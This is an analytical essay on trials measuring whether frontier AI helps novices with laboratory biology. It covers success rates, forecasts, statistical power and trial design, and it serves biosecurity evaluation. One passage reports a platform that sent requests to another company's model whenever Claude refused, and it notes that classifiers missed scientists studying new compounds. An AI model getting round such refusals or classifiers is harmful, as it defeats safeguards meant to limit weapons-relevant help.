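The main outcome was completing all three core tasks. Four people in the AI arm (5.2%) and five in the control arm (6.6%) did so, a risk ratio of 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). This interval is consistent with AI access cutting the success rate from 6.6% to below 2% or raising it to 17%.

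| Task | AI arm | Control arm | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 82% | 78% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA measurement | 10% | 7% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

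Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that, with so few successes, one or two lucky participants can change the result. If two more people in the AI arm had finished, the risk ratio would have been 1.18, and AI would have looked mildly helpful.

The nine successes also seem to have come from unusually able people. If success at cloning and success at virus production had been unrelated, only about 2% of the control arm would have managed both, but 6.6% managed both and cell culture too. The trial's main result therefore mostly reflects how a small group at the top of each arm performed, and much less how the average novice did.

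After the trial ended, the researchers changed one rule that affects the main outcome. They lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the small quantities of material they had supplied made the original target unrealistic. They still didn't know who was in which arm, so they can't have chosen the new figure to favour one. The lower threshold led to the odd result that more people in the AI arm passed the final test for virus production (14) than the intermediate test (10), which measured something else.

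### A trial planned for a much easier set of tasks

Hong and colleagues had expected a far higher completion rate than the trial found. Based on pilot simulations, they planned for 18.8% of the control arm and 40.4% of the AI arm to complete the core tasks. They needed about 75 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting a gap that size, and they recruited that many. Their predictions were furthest off for cloning, where they assumed that 58.5% of the control arm and 85.5% of the AI arm would succeed, but fewer than one in five did in either arm.

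Fewer successes reduced the trial's statistical power. Using the control arm's actual success rate of 6.6%, the researchers calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. It had a 73% chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would have raised the rate to about 17%. By the standard formula, a trial would need about 250 people in each arm, more than three times as many as took part, for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the success rate from this base.

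Outside forecasters were too optimistic as well. The Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the results before they came out. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the group's median forecast was 12% for the control arm and 27% for the AI arm.

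| Group | Forecast for the control arm | Forecast for the AI arm |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists know this work best, but their predictions were the least accurate, mainly because they expected novices to do well without AI. People who have done a procedure for years may forget how hard it was to learn. There were only 17 virologists, though, so the comparison between groups is noisy.

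The results only slightly changed the forecasters' estimates of the chance that humans would cause a very large disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. Of the 65 who answered again after seeing the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When asked to imagine a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm and 5% of the control arm succeeded, they put the risk at 0.7%.

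The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI arm was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. Half of the 2026 forecasts fell between 6% and 7.5%, which is close agreement given that the original result came from only four successful participants.

### Cell culture in two analyses

Cell culture was the core task that most participants completed, so the trial provided more information about it. Among everyone randomised, 68.8% of the AI arm and 55.3% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.059). Hong and colleagues also ran a per-protocol analysis of the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions. In that group, 79.7% of the AI arm and 62.5% of the control arm succeeded (p = 0.025).

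The per-protocol analysis adds almost no evidence that AI helped people who persisted. The risk ratio hardly changes between the two analyses, from 1.25 to 1.28. The per-protocol analysis drops 13 people from the AI arm and 12 from the control arm, and only two of those dropped from each arm had succeeded. Removing about the same number of failures from each arm raises both success rates and makes the p-value smaller.

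The smaller p-value also calls for caution, because the researchers used a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit from AI, and did not correct for having four secondary outcomes. They reasoned that each outcome reflects a distinct skill. A Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.0125. I still think the effect is probably real, because the AI arm was also faster. Half of the AI arm had succeeded by day 31, while the control arm did not reach that point until day 45. Participants who succeeded typically needed three attempts in the AI arm and four in the control arm.

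### Pooling the five tasks

The main outcome counts someone who completed two core tasks and failed the third the same as someone who never started. To use more of the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all five tasks at once. The model accounts for differences in task difficulty and participant skill. It also assumes that the effects of AI on the tasks are related, so results on one task inform the estimate for another.

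The reanalysis changes the combined risk ratio for the three core tasks from 0.79 to 1.32 (interval 0.69 to 2.35). For a typical task of this kind, including ones outside the trial, the estimate is 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62). The researchers estimate a probability of about 86% that AI helps at all on such a task.

The pooled estimate is probably a better guide to the average novice than the main outcome, because it doesn't depend on nine people. But the researchers chose this analysis after seeing the low completion rates. It also relies on the assumption that AI helps with different tasks to a similar degree, and the chat logs give a reason to doubt that. Hong and colleagues found that participants could get usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often gave wrong sequences and materials for cloning.

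### Further along, but not finished

The researchers also divided the four main tasks into 22 steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead on 21 of them. (Active Site's own summary lists 17 steps, with the AI arm ahead on 16.) This is much weaker evidence than 21 heads in 22 coin flips, because the same people did all the steps and nobody could reach the fifth step of a task without passing the fourth. In a separate analysis of how far each person got, the probability that AI helped was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

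The one exception was the last step of cloning, where the control arm did slightly better. So AI helped more people start and get further, but did not help more of them finish. Hong and colleagues suggest that people who reach later steps may be more likely to finish eventually. That matters for the standard target, a novice at home with no deadline, who could keep working after week eight. But their suggestion could be wrong if the AI mostly helped people past the easy steps and left them stuck at the same hard one.

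### How people used the AI

Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day. Their total use over the eight weeks ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens (the word fragments developers use to measure text).

About 40% of them never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask whether cells look healthy. The true share may be lower, because the researchers couldn't export files from Claude, which produced about a quarter of the AI text in the trial, and so left it out of the count.

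Heavier AI use did not predict success. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence that more AI use doesn't simply lead to better results, but the evidence is fairly weak. They tested this only for cell culture, and the interval for the effect of heavier use runs from somewhat lower odds of success to nearly three times the odds. People who are struggling also tend to ask more questions, which would hide a benefit. The clearest predictor of success in cell culture was the nonverbal reasoning score, and there was no sign that AI helped high scorers more than low scorers.

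Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Those in the AI arm divided their time among three companies' models, so chatbots as a group might have ranked higher. Still, a video can show how to handle cells without contaminating them, which is hard to explain in text.

As the trial went on, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the control arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar levels of effort and frustration, so harder work in general doesn't seem to explain the AI arm's disappointment.

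### Scores against the standard target

These scores are the same as in the earlier comparison of three targets. The last column is new and shows whether each feature made uplift easier or harder to find.

| Domain | Score | Reason | Likely effect on measured uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | 4 | Almost no practical experience, but mostly science students with high reasoning scores | Unclear: able people use AI better but need it less |
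| Recruitment | 1 | Advertisements and hourly pay | Small |
| Setting | 1 | One fully equipped laboratory | Hides any help with setting up a laboratory |
| Organisation | 2 | AI training, free materials, no safety classifiers | Training and open models favour uplift; free materials hide help with obtaining them |
| Flexibility of delivery | 3 | Any model from three companies and no set prompts, but only during sessions | Hides uplift, since real users have AI at home |
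| Flexibility of adherence | 3 | No required AI use, but attendance checks and a completion bonus | Small |
| Follow-up | 2 | Eight weeks, with computer activity recorded | Hides uplift if people with AI were close to finishing |
| Primary outcome | 3 | Real laboratory products that stand in for a harmful one | Hides partial gains, since people had to complete all three tasks |
| Primary analysis | 5 | Everyone counted in the assigned arm, with dropouts as failures | Small, since similar numbers dropped out of each arm |

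The trial is explanatory in its setting and its models. Participants worked in a fully stocked laboratory, which a novice would not have at home, and used models without the safeguards in the public versions. The trial is pragmatic in how freely people used the AI during a session. They decided which model to use, what to ask and whether to use AI at all, and some hardly used it. The middling scores for flexibility come from the rules around the sessions rather than from how participants used the AI during them.

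This mixture makes the result hard to interpret. A fully explanatory trial would have given the unrestricted models to people skilled at using them. In this trial, bad advice, poor prompting or poor manual skill could each explain the AI arm's results, and telling them apart requires the chat logs and laboratory notebooks.

### Where the cloning task went wrong

Rodriguez and colleagues reviewed those records for the AI arm's cloning task. Before starting the lab work, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a set of 17 and pick a method that would join them. A chatbot ought to help with a planning problem like this, which has a checkable answer.

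In the original analysis, 60 of the 77 people in the AI arm requested materials, 56 requested the correct ones, and 12 completed the task. It therefore looked as if 44 people had known what to do but failed to do it in the laboratory.

But many of the 56 had ordered other pieces along with the correct ones. Rodriguez and colleagues checked which pieces each person had used in the last attempt and found that 27 had used a combination that couldn't work. Another four had used the right pieces but the wrong method.

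| Stage of the cloning task | People in the AI arm |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the arm | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used a workable combination in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

Of the 48 people who requested materials and failed, 31 were following a plan that could not have worked, however skillfully they carried it out. This is strong evidence against the view that hands-on skill was the only barrier.

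Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed. Rodriguez and colleagues calculate that the success rate at the bench could be as high as 41% (12 of 29), compared with 21% (12 of the original 56).

The 41% success rate at the bench is an upper estimate, because the 29 people with workable plans aren't a random sample of those who tried. People careful enough to get the plan right are probably more careful at the bench too. Counting only the last attempt may also raise the figure, because someone who failed at the bench with a workable plan and then switched to a bad one would count as a planning failure. If everyone with a bad plan would have failed at the bench anyway, the rate would be 12 of 60, or 20%. The true rate for a typical participant is probably between 20% and 41%. The sample is also small, and the 95% interval around the 41% from sampling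 error alone is about 26% to 59%.

These numbers better explain why people in the AI arm failed than why AI made no difference. Explaining the latter would require the same count for the control arm, whose members made the same choices without a chatbot and succeeded slightly more often. An equal number of planning mistakes in the control arm would mean the models didn't help with this step, while a lower number would mean they did some harm.

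### Newer models on the same choices

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants in 2025. The newer models also handle badly written prompts better, which matters a good deal for novices. The researchers expect a future trial could find more uplift.

A rough calculation suggests what better plans alone might add. If a newer model had given all 60 people who requested materials a workable plan, and 41% of them had then succeeded, the AI arm would have had about 25 successes, or 32%, compared with its actual 16% and the control arm's 18%. For the reasons above, this is a generous estimate of the gain from better plans. A newer model could still exceed it, because better advice might also help people at the bench or encourage some of the 17 who never requested materials.

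All of this assumes that people would follow the advice. Replaying old decisions on a new model tests only the model, so checking that assumption would require a trial with people. *BenchBench-Cloning*, an October 2026 test of how well models plan this type of work, has the same limitation. It cautions that it does not directly measure whether models improve results in the lab, and it gives each model a single request with no chance to revise its plan after a failure. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* concludes that AI is widening access to certain technical steps but can't yet automate the whole process.

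### The argument over tacit knowledge

Many people found the trial's result reassuring because it seemed to confirm an old argument about biological weapons. Laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skills and intuitions that are hard to write down because they come from personal experience. A chatbot can only pass on what people can put into words. If novices fail because they lack tacit knowledge, better models won't change much and a government can rely on the barrier for years, but if they fail because of bad advice, the barrier could disappear with the next model.

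Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object to treating tacit knowledge as a single obstacle. They distinguish muscle memory, expert judgement that could be written down but usually hasn't been, and knowledge spread across a team. They estimate that a novice can learn manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to run a whole protocol correctly and recognise common failures takes weeks to months, by their estimates, and only learning to diagnose undocumented problems takes years. They argue that misuse may require only the basic skills, in which case a novice's inexperience would offer little protection.

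Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are within reach, citing the 131,500 biology degrees that American universities awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter iGEM, a synthetic biology competition, each year. These figures are less convincing than they sound, because those students have teachers, working equipment and classmates to ask, and the novice in the standard target has none of these.

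The trial is better evidence because its participants had no teacher, and some of its results support Jia and colleagues. About four in five participants passed the pipetting test. More than half of the control arm succeeded at cell culture, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor. Most of those who tried cloning failed, and the typical failure began with a bad plan.

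Other results support the tacit-knowledge argument. Most people with a workable cloning plan still failed, and the great majority failed at virus production even though the researchers supplied the equipment and materials. Jia and colleagues rely partly on about 60 years of combined laboratory experience, the kind of experience that led the virologists to predict that 30% of novices would succeed without AI.

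Both sides can also explain the low completion rate. Eight weeks of half-days is about four weeks of full-time work, near the short end of what Jia and colleagues think a novice needs to run a whole protocol. A six-month trial would better distinguish the two views. If most people in both arms eventually finished, a lack of basic skill would seem to slow novices down more than stop them.

Even Jia and colleagues accept that the need for expert judgement is a real obstacle for novices. The trial didn't test such judgement, since every task had an established solution. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tested it in AI agents, using 20 real decisions from laboratory records. This is a different test from LAB-Bench, which Scale AI's novices took. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one, and the best two met only about 41% of the grading criteria.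 One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the relevant knowledge. An expert working with such an agent could supply the hint, but a novice usually wouldn't know that one was needed.

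## The Los Alamos pilot and the case against hypothesis testing

Researchers in the eight-week trial had to go back through chat logs and notebooks to find out why so many novices failed at cloning. In an earlier and much smaller study at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, observers watched the participants at work. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. They argue that uplift studies should describe how people use AI and stop testing statistically whether it helps.

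### Ten novices and a three-day task

The participants were ten Los Alamos employees who had never done hands-on laboratory work. The researchers randomly assigned five to use the internet alone and five to use the internet and ChatGPT running OpenAI's o1 model. Each participant worked alone and tried to get harmless bacteria to make a precursor of insulin. This kind of procedure is common and takes about three days. Anyone who failed could try once more.

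Observers recorded whether each person passed the day's checks and how they used the AI, the internet and the equipment. When someone got stuck, an expert offered help, for example with wording another prompt.

| Result | Internet only | ChatGPT and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the first day at the first attempt | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Passed all three days at the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
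| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Final sample contained the protein | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The researchers had defined success as finding the protein, so the last row matters most. If AI made no difference, chance would put the AI arm ahead by at least the margin in that row half the time. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 32 percentage points worse with AI to 60 points better. The expert help also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it may have helped some people in the control arm succeed who would otherwise have failed. Romero-Severson and colleagues say the study was too small for a statistical conclusion and describe the results only as consistent with uplift.

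Against the standard target of a novice working alone with publicly released models, the pilot scores 4 for eligibility, 3 for its outcome and 5 for its analysis. Recruitment, setting and follow-up each score 1 because the researchers recruited from their own institution's staff, used an equipped laboratory and monitored participants closely. Organisation and both kinds of flexibility each score 2 because participants had free materials, experts on hand, a single AI model and encouragement to use its research mode.

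### The red button

The original plan was more ambitious than the published study. When OpenAI (2024) announced the project, it hoped to measure how much GPT-4o could help both experts and novices through voice and vision. For example, a novice could point a camera at an unfamiliar machine and ask what to do. The published comparison included no experts, and participants typed their questions.

Volunteers had tried a version with video, voice and text during the study's design. Most found it distracting and ended up relying on the written instructions. Some disliked the voice or thought the AI interrupted with too many questions, and others struggled to give the camera a good view of their work. ChatGPT also kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that didn't have one. *Press the Red Button, Dave* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, points out that a confident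 mistake like this can waste hours and make unsafe improvisation more likely.

The problem seemed to go away when the researchers switched to o1 and a text interface. Because they made both changes at once, nobody can tell which one fixed it. Participants then complained that o1's answers were so detailed that reading them slowed their work.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that researchers test custom interfaces rigorously and remove anything in a study that makes the AI awkward to use. This is good advice for a best-case test, but a pragmatic trial should keep an awkward interface if the public has to use the same one. Romero-Severson and colleagues say their video and voice interface was less refined than public ones, so it was a poor guide to both best-case and ordinary use.

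### The argument for description

Romero-Severson and colleagues think hypothesis testing suits uplift studies poorly because people vary so much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and because success is hard to measure. They also argue that regulators and developers do not face a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer. Someone designing a safeguard needs to know how AI changes what people do, such as how a novice reacts to an error.

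They call this approach "description over power". Researchers would divide a procedure into segments, let participants attempt each segment even if they failed the one before, and record the number and type of mistakes. Observations of how participants used the AI would matter as much as the success rates.

Their own paper contains little of this. It doesn't report how many mistakes people made or explain why five of the nine who reached the second day on the first attempt failed there. Most of the detailed observations come from the design stage. Each day's work also depended on the previous day's, so only one person in the control arm reached the third day on the first attempt.

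Romero-Severson and colleagues offer a rule of thumb for sample size. The AI arm should be about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker would give up after a failure, so an attacker with a 1% chance of giving up calls for 100 people. The rule makes some sense, because if 1% of such an attacker's attempts succeed, the attacker will eventually succeed about half the time, so even a 1% success rate matters. But at that rate, a study with 100 people would have only a 63% chance of recording at least one success, and a 95% chance would take about 300 people. By the same rule, the pilot's five AI users correspond to an attacker with a 20% chance of giving up after each failure.

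They also recommend a task that almost nobody can complete without AI. Their own task was too easy, and they suggest adding obstacles such as a tight time limit or mislabelled samples. This advice seems inconsistent with abandoning hypothesis tests, because the main reason to want a low success rate in the control arm is to make a difference between the arms easier to detect.

### A stricter threshold

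*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (May 2026) takes nearly the opposite approach. Its 33 guidelines tell researchers to register their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data, choose one main outcome, and report effect sizes with 95% confidence intervals. For a new claim that AI caused an effect, they recommend a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The paper's reasoning is that early studies set precedents, and that researchers in a new field can analyse their data in many ways, which makes them more likely to find an effect by chance.

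This threshold requires large trials. The guidelines suggest planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations if there is no better estimate. By the standard formula, a trial needs about 330 to 590 people to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect in that range, roughly 70% more than with the usual threshold. No result from the Los Alamos pilot could have met the stricter threshold. Even if all five AI users had succeeded and everyone in the control arm had failed, the usual two-sided exact test would have given a p-value of about 0.008.

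A strict threshold also favours outcomes that are easy to measure many times. The result from novices who answered written biology questions for Scale AI easily meets the threshold, while the gap in cell culture in the eight-week trial (p = 0.059) is far from meeting it. The guidelines warn that an effect on a poorly chosen measure is "a credible answer to the wrong question", but a reader who looked only at p-values would still trust the written test more than the laboratory trial.

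The threshold guards only against false alarms. For claims of no effect, the guidelines suggest considering equivalence testing. Researchers decide in advance on the smallest effect that would matter, and conclude that there is no meaningful uplift only if the confidence interval excludes effects of that size or larger. The eight-week trial could not have supported that conclusion, because its interval included more than a doubling of the success rate.

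### Which side is right

The two positions are closer than they look. The guidelines treat p-values as a matter of degree and recommend describing evidence as "suggestive" or "strong" instead of significant or not significant. They also recommend pilot studies, chat logs, screen recordings and interviews. Romero-Severson and colleagues agree that larger studies are better and would like a consortium to run one. The 0.005 threshold applies to causal claims, so a pilot that its researchers present as exploratory doesn't have to meet it.

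They do disagree about whether a study needs to estimate the overall effect, and the guidelines' position is stronger. Variation between people is a good reason to recruit more of them, but it doesn't make a comparison meaningless. It also makes five people a poor basis for a general description. Measuring an effect can also settle disagreements. According to METR's post on the eight-week trial, experts had disagreed about how well novices would do without AI. The trial measured the novices' success rate, which observation could not have established without counting.

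Romero-Severson and colleagues are right that the evidence rarely gives a clear yes or no. An estimate with a confidence interval doesn't require one, and it makes the uncertainty harder to ignore. Findings described without an interval are easy to overstate. Five months before the paper was published, Los Alamos National Laboratory announced in a news item, *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research* (2025), that the findings show "ways AI can uplift the skills of novice actors". The news item did not mention the control arm or the number of participants.

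Romero-Severson and colleagues also suggest a safeguard based on the pilot, in which models would refuse to give specific instructions for operating common laboratory equipment. But the AI's instructions in the pilot were wrong, so a refusal might send a novice to the manufacturer's manual, where the instructions are right. Researchers would have to compare people who face the safeguard with people who don't to find out whether it hinders anyone.

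Knowledge about how AI helps or misleads people doesn't always last longer than an estimate of how much it helps. The red-button problem, the pilot's most memorable finding, had apparently disappeared before the main comparison began.

Some decisions don't need an ordinary significance test. *Conceptualizing two types of randomized control trials* explains Schwartz and Lellouch's argument for this. If two treatments work equally well, a doctor loses nothing by choosing either, so a pragmatic trial only has to avoid recommending the worse one. That takes less than half as many patients as an ordinary significance test. A developer could use the same reasoning to choose between two safeguards that are equally inconvenient for users. It wouldn't work for deciding whether to add an inconvenient safeguard at all, because a safeguard that does nothing would still inconvenience users.

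### Understanding without ideal conditions

Schwartz and Lellouch, quoted by Glasziou and colleagues, described the explanatory approach as "aimed at understanding". Drug trials with this aim usually use conditions that favour the treatment. Researchers might give the highest safe dose to patients with the most room to improve, and take many measurements to see whether the drug works the way they expect.

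The Los Alamos study was designed to show how AI helps its users, but it didn't test the best case. Its AI users were laboratory beginners who struggled with overly long answers, and a skilled user might have got much more from the same model. OpenAI's trial of biologists with an unrestricted GPT-4 was closer to a best case, but its scores out of ten reveal little about how the AI helped. A low PRECIS-2 score doesn't show which of these two kinds of study a trial is, because the tool rates the trial's conditions, not what its researchers hope to learn.

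The pilot also differed from a typical explanatory trial because it mostly generated hypotheses. Testing a hypothesis still requires a comparison and enough participants to make the result informative.

### What five people can show

A single case can show that something is possible. Two people with no laboratory experience made the protein without AI, though perhaps with some expert help, so inexperience is not an absolute barrier to this task. One volunteer looked for a red button that the model had made up, so a model's instructions can include things that do not exist.

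Five people are also likely to reveal common problems. If a problem affects half of all users, there is a 97% chance that at least one of the five will have it. If it affects one user in twenty, the chance is only 23%. If none of the five has a particular problem, it could still affect up to about 45% of users.

A small study can show more when a large one has already measured how people do without AI. Suppose a large trial had found that only 1% of novices could complete a task using the internet. If three of five similar people then succeeded with a new model under the same conditions, chance would be a poor explanation, because at a 1% success rate, three or more of five people would succeed in only about one in 100,000 such studies.

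### Close observation inside a larger trial

Researchers can measure outcomes in many people and closely observe a few of them in the same trial. Glasziou and colleagues recommend adding an explanatory sub-study to a large pragmatic trial, and note that most of the big Covid vaccine trials did something similar, for example by taking extra blood samples from some participants. In an uplift trial of 300 people, researchers could log everyone's computer activity and choose 20 people at random from each arm to observe closely.

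Observing both arms would let researchers count the same mistakes with and without AI, which the reanalysis of the cloning task did not do. Choosing at random which people to observe would also give some indication of whether being watched changes the results, although with 40 people researchers could detect only a large change.

Observers should intervene only for safety until they have recorded whether a participant passed a stage. They could then provide a working sample so that everyone can attempt the next stage. The success rate would still measure unaided work, and the trial would also produce the information about each segment that Romero-Severson and colleagues want. Some researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed also favour measuring parts of a task separately.

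The chat logs of the other participants would show how common each behaviour is. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* includes categories that researchers could adapt, such as asking for a direct answer, asking for an explanation and checking what the AI said. People should check a sample of the labels by hand, because the automatic labelling in that study appears to have been unreliable. Researchers should fix the main outcome and most of the categories in advance but leave room to add others, since nobody would have predicted an imaginary red button. METR's post mentions the difficulty of searching hundreds of pages of conversation for bad advice, and with notes from the observed participants, researchers would know where to start looking.

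## Choosing participants, support, AI use, follow-up and outcomes

Anyone planning an uplift trial has to decide whom to recruit, how much to help them, how they may use the AI, how long to give them and what to count as success. Each of these choices can range from explanatory to pragmatic.

| Choice | Explanatory extreme | Pragmatic extreme |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | People selected for ability, motivation and skill with AI | Anyone with about the same training as the target user |
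| Support | Training, materials, an equipped workplace and expert help | Only what the target user could get |
| AI use | One fixed model without safeguards, used as specialists direct | Any public model, used at any hour and in any way |
| Follow-up | A short, closely monitored period | Months of work with no monitoring or deadline |
| Outcomes | Scores on part of the task, among people who followed the plan | Completion of the whole task, among everyone assigned to each arm |

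Few trials should choose all pragmatic or all explanatory options from the table. A good choice fits the target scenario and still lets researchers detect an effect with the number of participants they can afford to recruit.

### Sixteen practitioners on running these trials

Published uplift studies often leave out the compromises behind their designs, so Paskov and colleagues interviewed researchers who had made those compromises. They approached 53 researchers, found first through published studies and then through recommendations, and 16 agreed to take part. The interviews took place in July and August 2025 and lasted 30 to 70 minutes. Two people independently labelled the topics in each transcript, and the team grouped these topics into nine common problems and nine kinds of solution.

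The studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000. Six were mainly about biology, and seven were at least partly about how much AI could help an attacker in the worst case.

The interviews record experience and opinion, so they can't show which designs work best. Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked at American institutions, and only one worked at an AI company. The eight-week laboratory trial, which shares two authors with the interview study, was still running for most of that summer, so nobody could use its results.

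The team also rated how specific each problem is to language models. Other kinds of trial also struggle to recruit the people of most interest. Cheating in the control arm and differences in skill have precedents too, but the usual remedies work less well with AI. The only problem to get the top rating was that a company can change the model during a study.

### Novices or scientists

Researchers cannot recruit attackers for these trials, so they use students and professionals instead. In an explanatory trial, they choose people who are able, motivated and good at using AI. These participants vary less and are more likely to finish, so the trial needs fewer of them, but the result describes a small and unusual group. In a pragmatic trial, researchers admit anyone with roughly the target user's training. This represents ordinary users better, but it takes a larger sample, and the average may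 hide large gains by a few people. Cost also affects the choice. One of the researchers who spoke to Paskov and colleagues had studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers' time was too expensive.

Both options assume that researchers have chosen the right target population. The eight-week trial and the Los Alamos pilot recruited novices, but Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives a reason to ask whether novices are the people to worry about. The company describes five cases in which people used its Claude models for biological research that could support weapons development. All of these users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

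In one case, a platform served dozens of life scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Its developers set it up to send requests to another company's model when Claude would refuse them. In a second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Safety classifiers confined this work to Anthropic's weakest models, and the company judges that the help was mainly clerical. A third user used Opus 5, a much stronger model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour. The last two cases went largely unblocked because Anthropic had built its classifier to keep novices from making known weapons, and these scientists were studying new compounds.

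These users had training and institutional support, and some knew how to get around a company's controls. A trial of novices provides little evidence about how much AI would help such people.

But the five cases are not a sample of attackers. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, quotes the biodefence scholar Gregory Koblentz, who warns that the cases don't show whether the research was linked to a state weapons programme. Another expert told Gounder that the cases are consistent with legitimate researchers wanting the same tools as their American and European colleagues. Anthropic also chose its most notable cases. When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, it found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. A search of that kind will mostly find scientists, and a novice whom the classifier stops at the first question leaves much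 less activity to report.

The cases are good evidence that some scientists who work with dangerous agents want these models and will go to some trouble to get them. They can't show how many would-be attackers are scientists. The size of the gain also matters. Suppose 1,000 novices attempt something dangerous, and AI raises their chance of success from 0.1% to 0.3%. That adds two successes. If 20 scientists make the attempt and AI raises their chance from 20% to 40%, that adds four. The risk ratio is higher for the novices (3 against 2), even though AI adds twice as many successes among the scientists.

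Biology trials should therefore include both trained scientists and novices, with enough of each to analyse them separately. Comparing the two afterwards rarely works if the trial wasn't sized for it, because detecting a 20-point difference between the gains of two equally sized groups takes about four times as many people as detecting an overall gain of 20 points.

Scientists are expensive to recruit, but a staggered release might make it cheaper to study them. One practitioner pointed out that companies often introduce products in stages anyway, which allows a comparison between people who have access and people who are still waiting. Anthropic thinks that the only safe way to offer its most advanced biological capabilities is through programmes for trusted users. If a company admitted approved biologists to such a programme in random order, researchers could measure how much the model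 speeds up the legitimate work of real scientists in their own laboratories. However, those waiting for access might use a competitor's model in the meantime.

For hacking, the same report supports studying less skilled users. A political activist with stolen access keys, several individual criminals and a state spy each ran campaigns against multiple victims. Anthropic judged that such campaigns would have needed many skilled operators only a year earlier. That judgement isn't based on a comparison with a control group, but it is a good reason for hacking trials to keep recruiting people below expert level.

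### Laboratories, advice and pay

Researchers can give participants a laboratory, materials and expert advice, or leave them to find their own. Full support removes obstacles unrelated to the AI's scientific advice, which makes it easier to see whether that advice helps. But the trial then can't measure any help the AI would have given with materials or equipment. Hong and colleagues, who supplied materials and equipment, warn against concluding from their trial that a novice could establish a working laboratory alone.

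Withholding support is more realistic for a lone novice, but it would be unsafe for most laboratory work. It would also make success very rare. If 1% of people succeeded without AI and 2% with it, a trial would need about 3,100 people in each arm to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference.

If a study is about novices, the best compromise is to provide a laboratory and separately test whether novices could set one up. In that separate test, participants could plan a workspace for a harmless experiment on a fixed budget, with or without AI, and specialists could judge whether the plan would work. If the study is about scientists, providing a well-equipped laboratory is already realistic.

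Participants' access to expert advice should depend on whether the target user has colleagues. In a study of novices working alone, staff should answer only questions about safety. Scientists usually have colleagues, so in a study of scientists, participants in both arms should be free to consult other people. Otherwise, the measured benefit of the AI will include answers that a colleague would have given just as well.

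Pay is harder to get right. A bonus for success makes participants try harder, as a committed attacker would, but Paskov and colleagues note that it can also give the control arm a reason to cheat. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* notes that a flat hourly wage gave most people doing the written tasks little reason to cheat, but also little reason to persist with a hard question. Researchers should pay a bonus for success when staff can supervise the control arm, and a flat rate when participants work at home.

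### Training everyone or leaving people alone

Training participants to use AI can change a trial's result more than any other kind of support. One practitioner expected little uplift in someone who had never used generative AI, but thought the same person might succeed after six months of learning about it.

Suppose that 10% of people in a trial succeed at a task without AI. AI raises the success rate to 30% for the 30% of users who are good enough at elicitation to get the model's best help. The other 70% of users still succeed 10% of the time, so the AI arm's average success rate is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 10% = 16%.

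The average gain is then 6 points instead of 20, which is much harder to detect. With a two-sided test at the 5% level and 90% power, the standard formula for the number of people in each arm is

n = 10.5 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

p₁ is the success rate in the control arm, p₂ is the rate in the AI arm, and 10.5 comes from the chosen power and significance level. The formula divides by the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the required sample size.

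| Share of the AI arm who elicit well | Success rate with AI | Average gain | People needed in each arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 20 points | 79 |
| 70% | 24% | 14 points | 146 |
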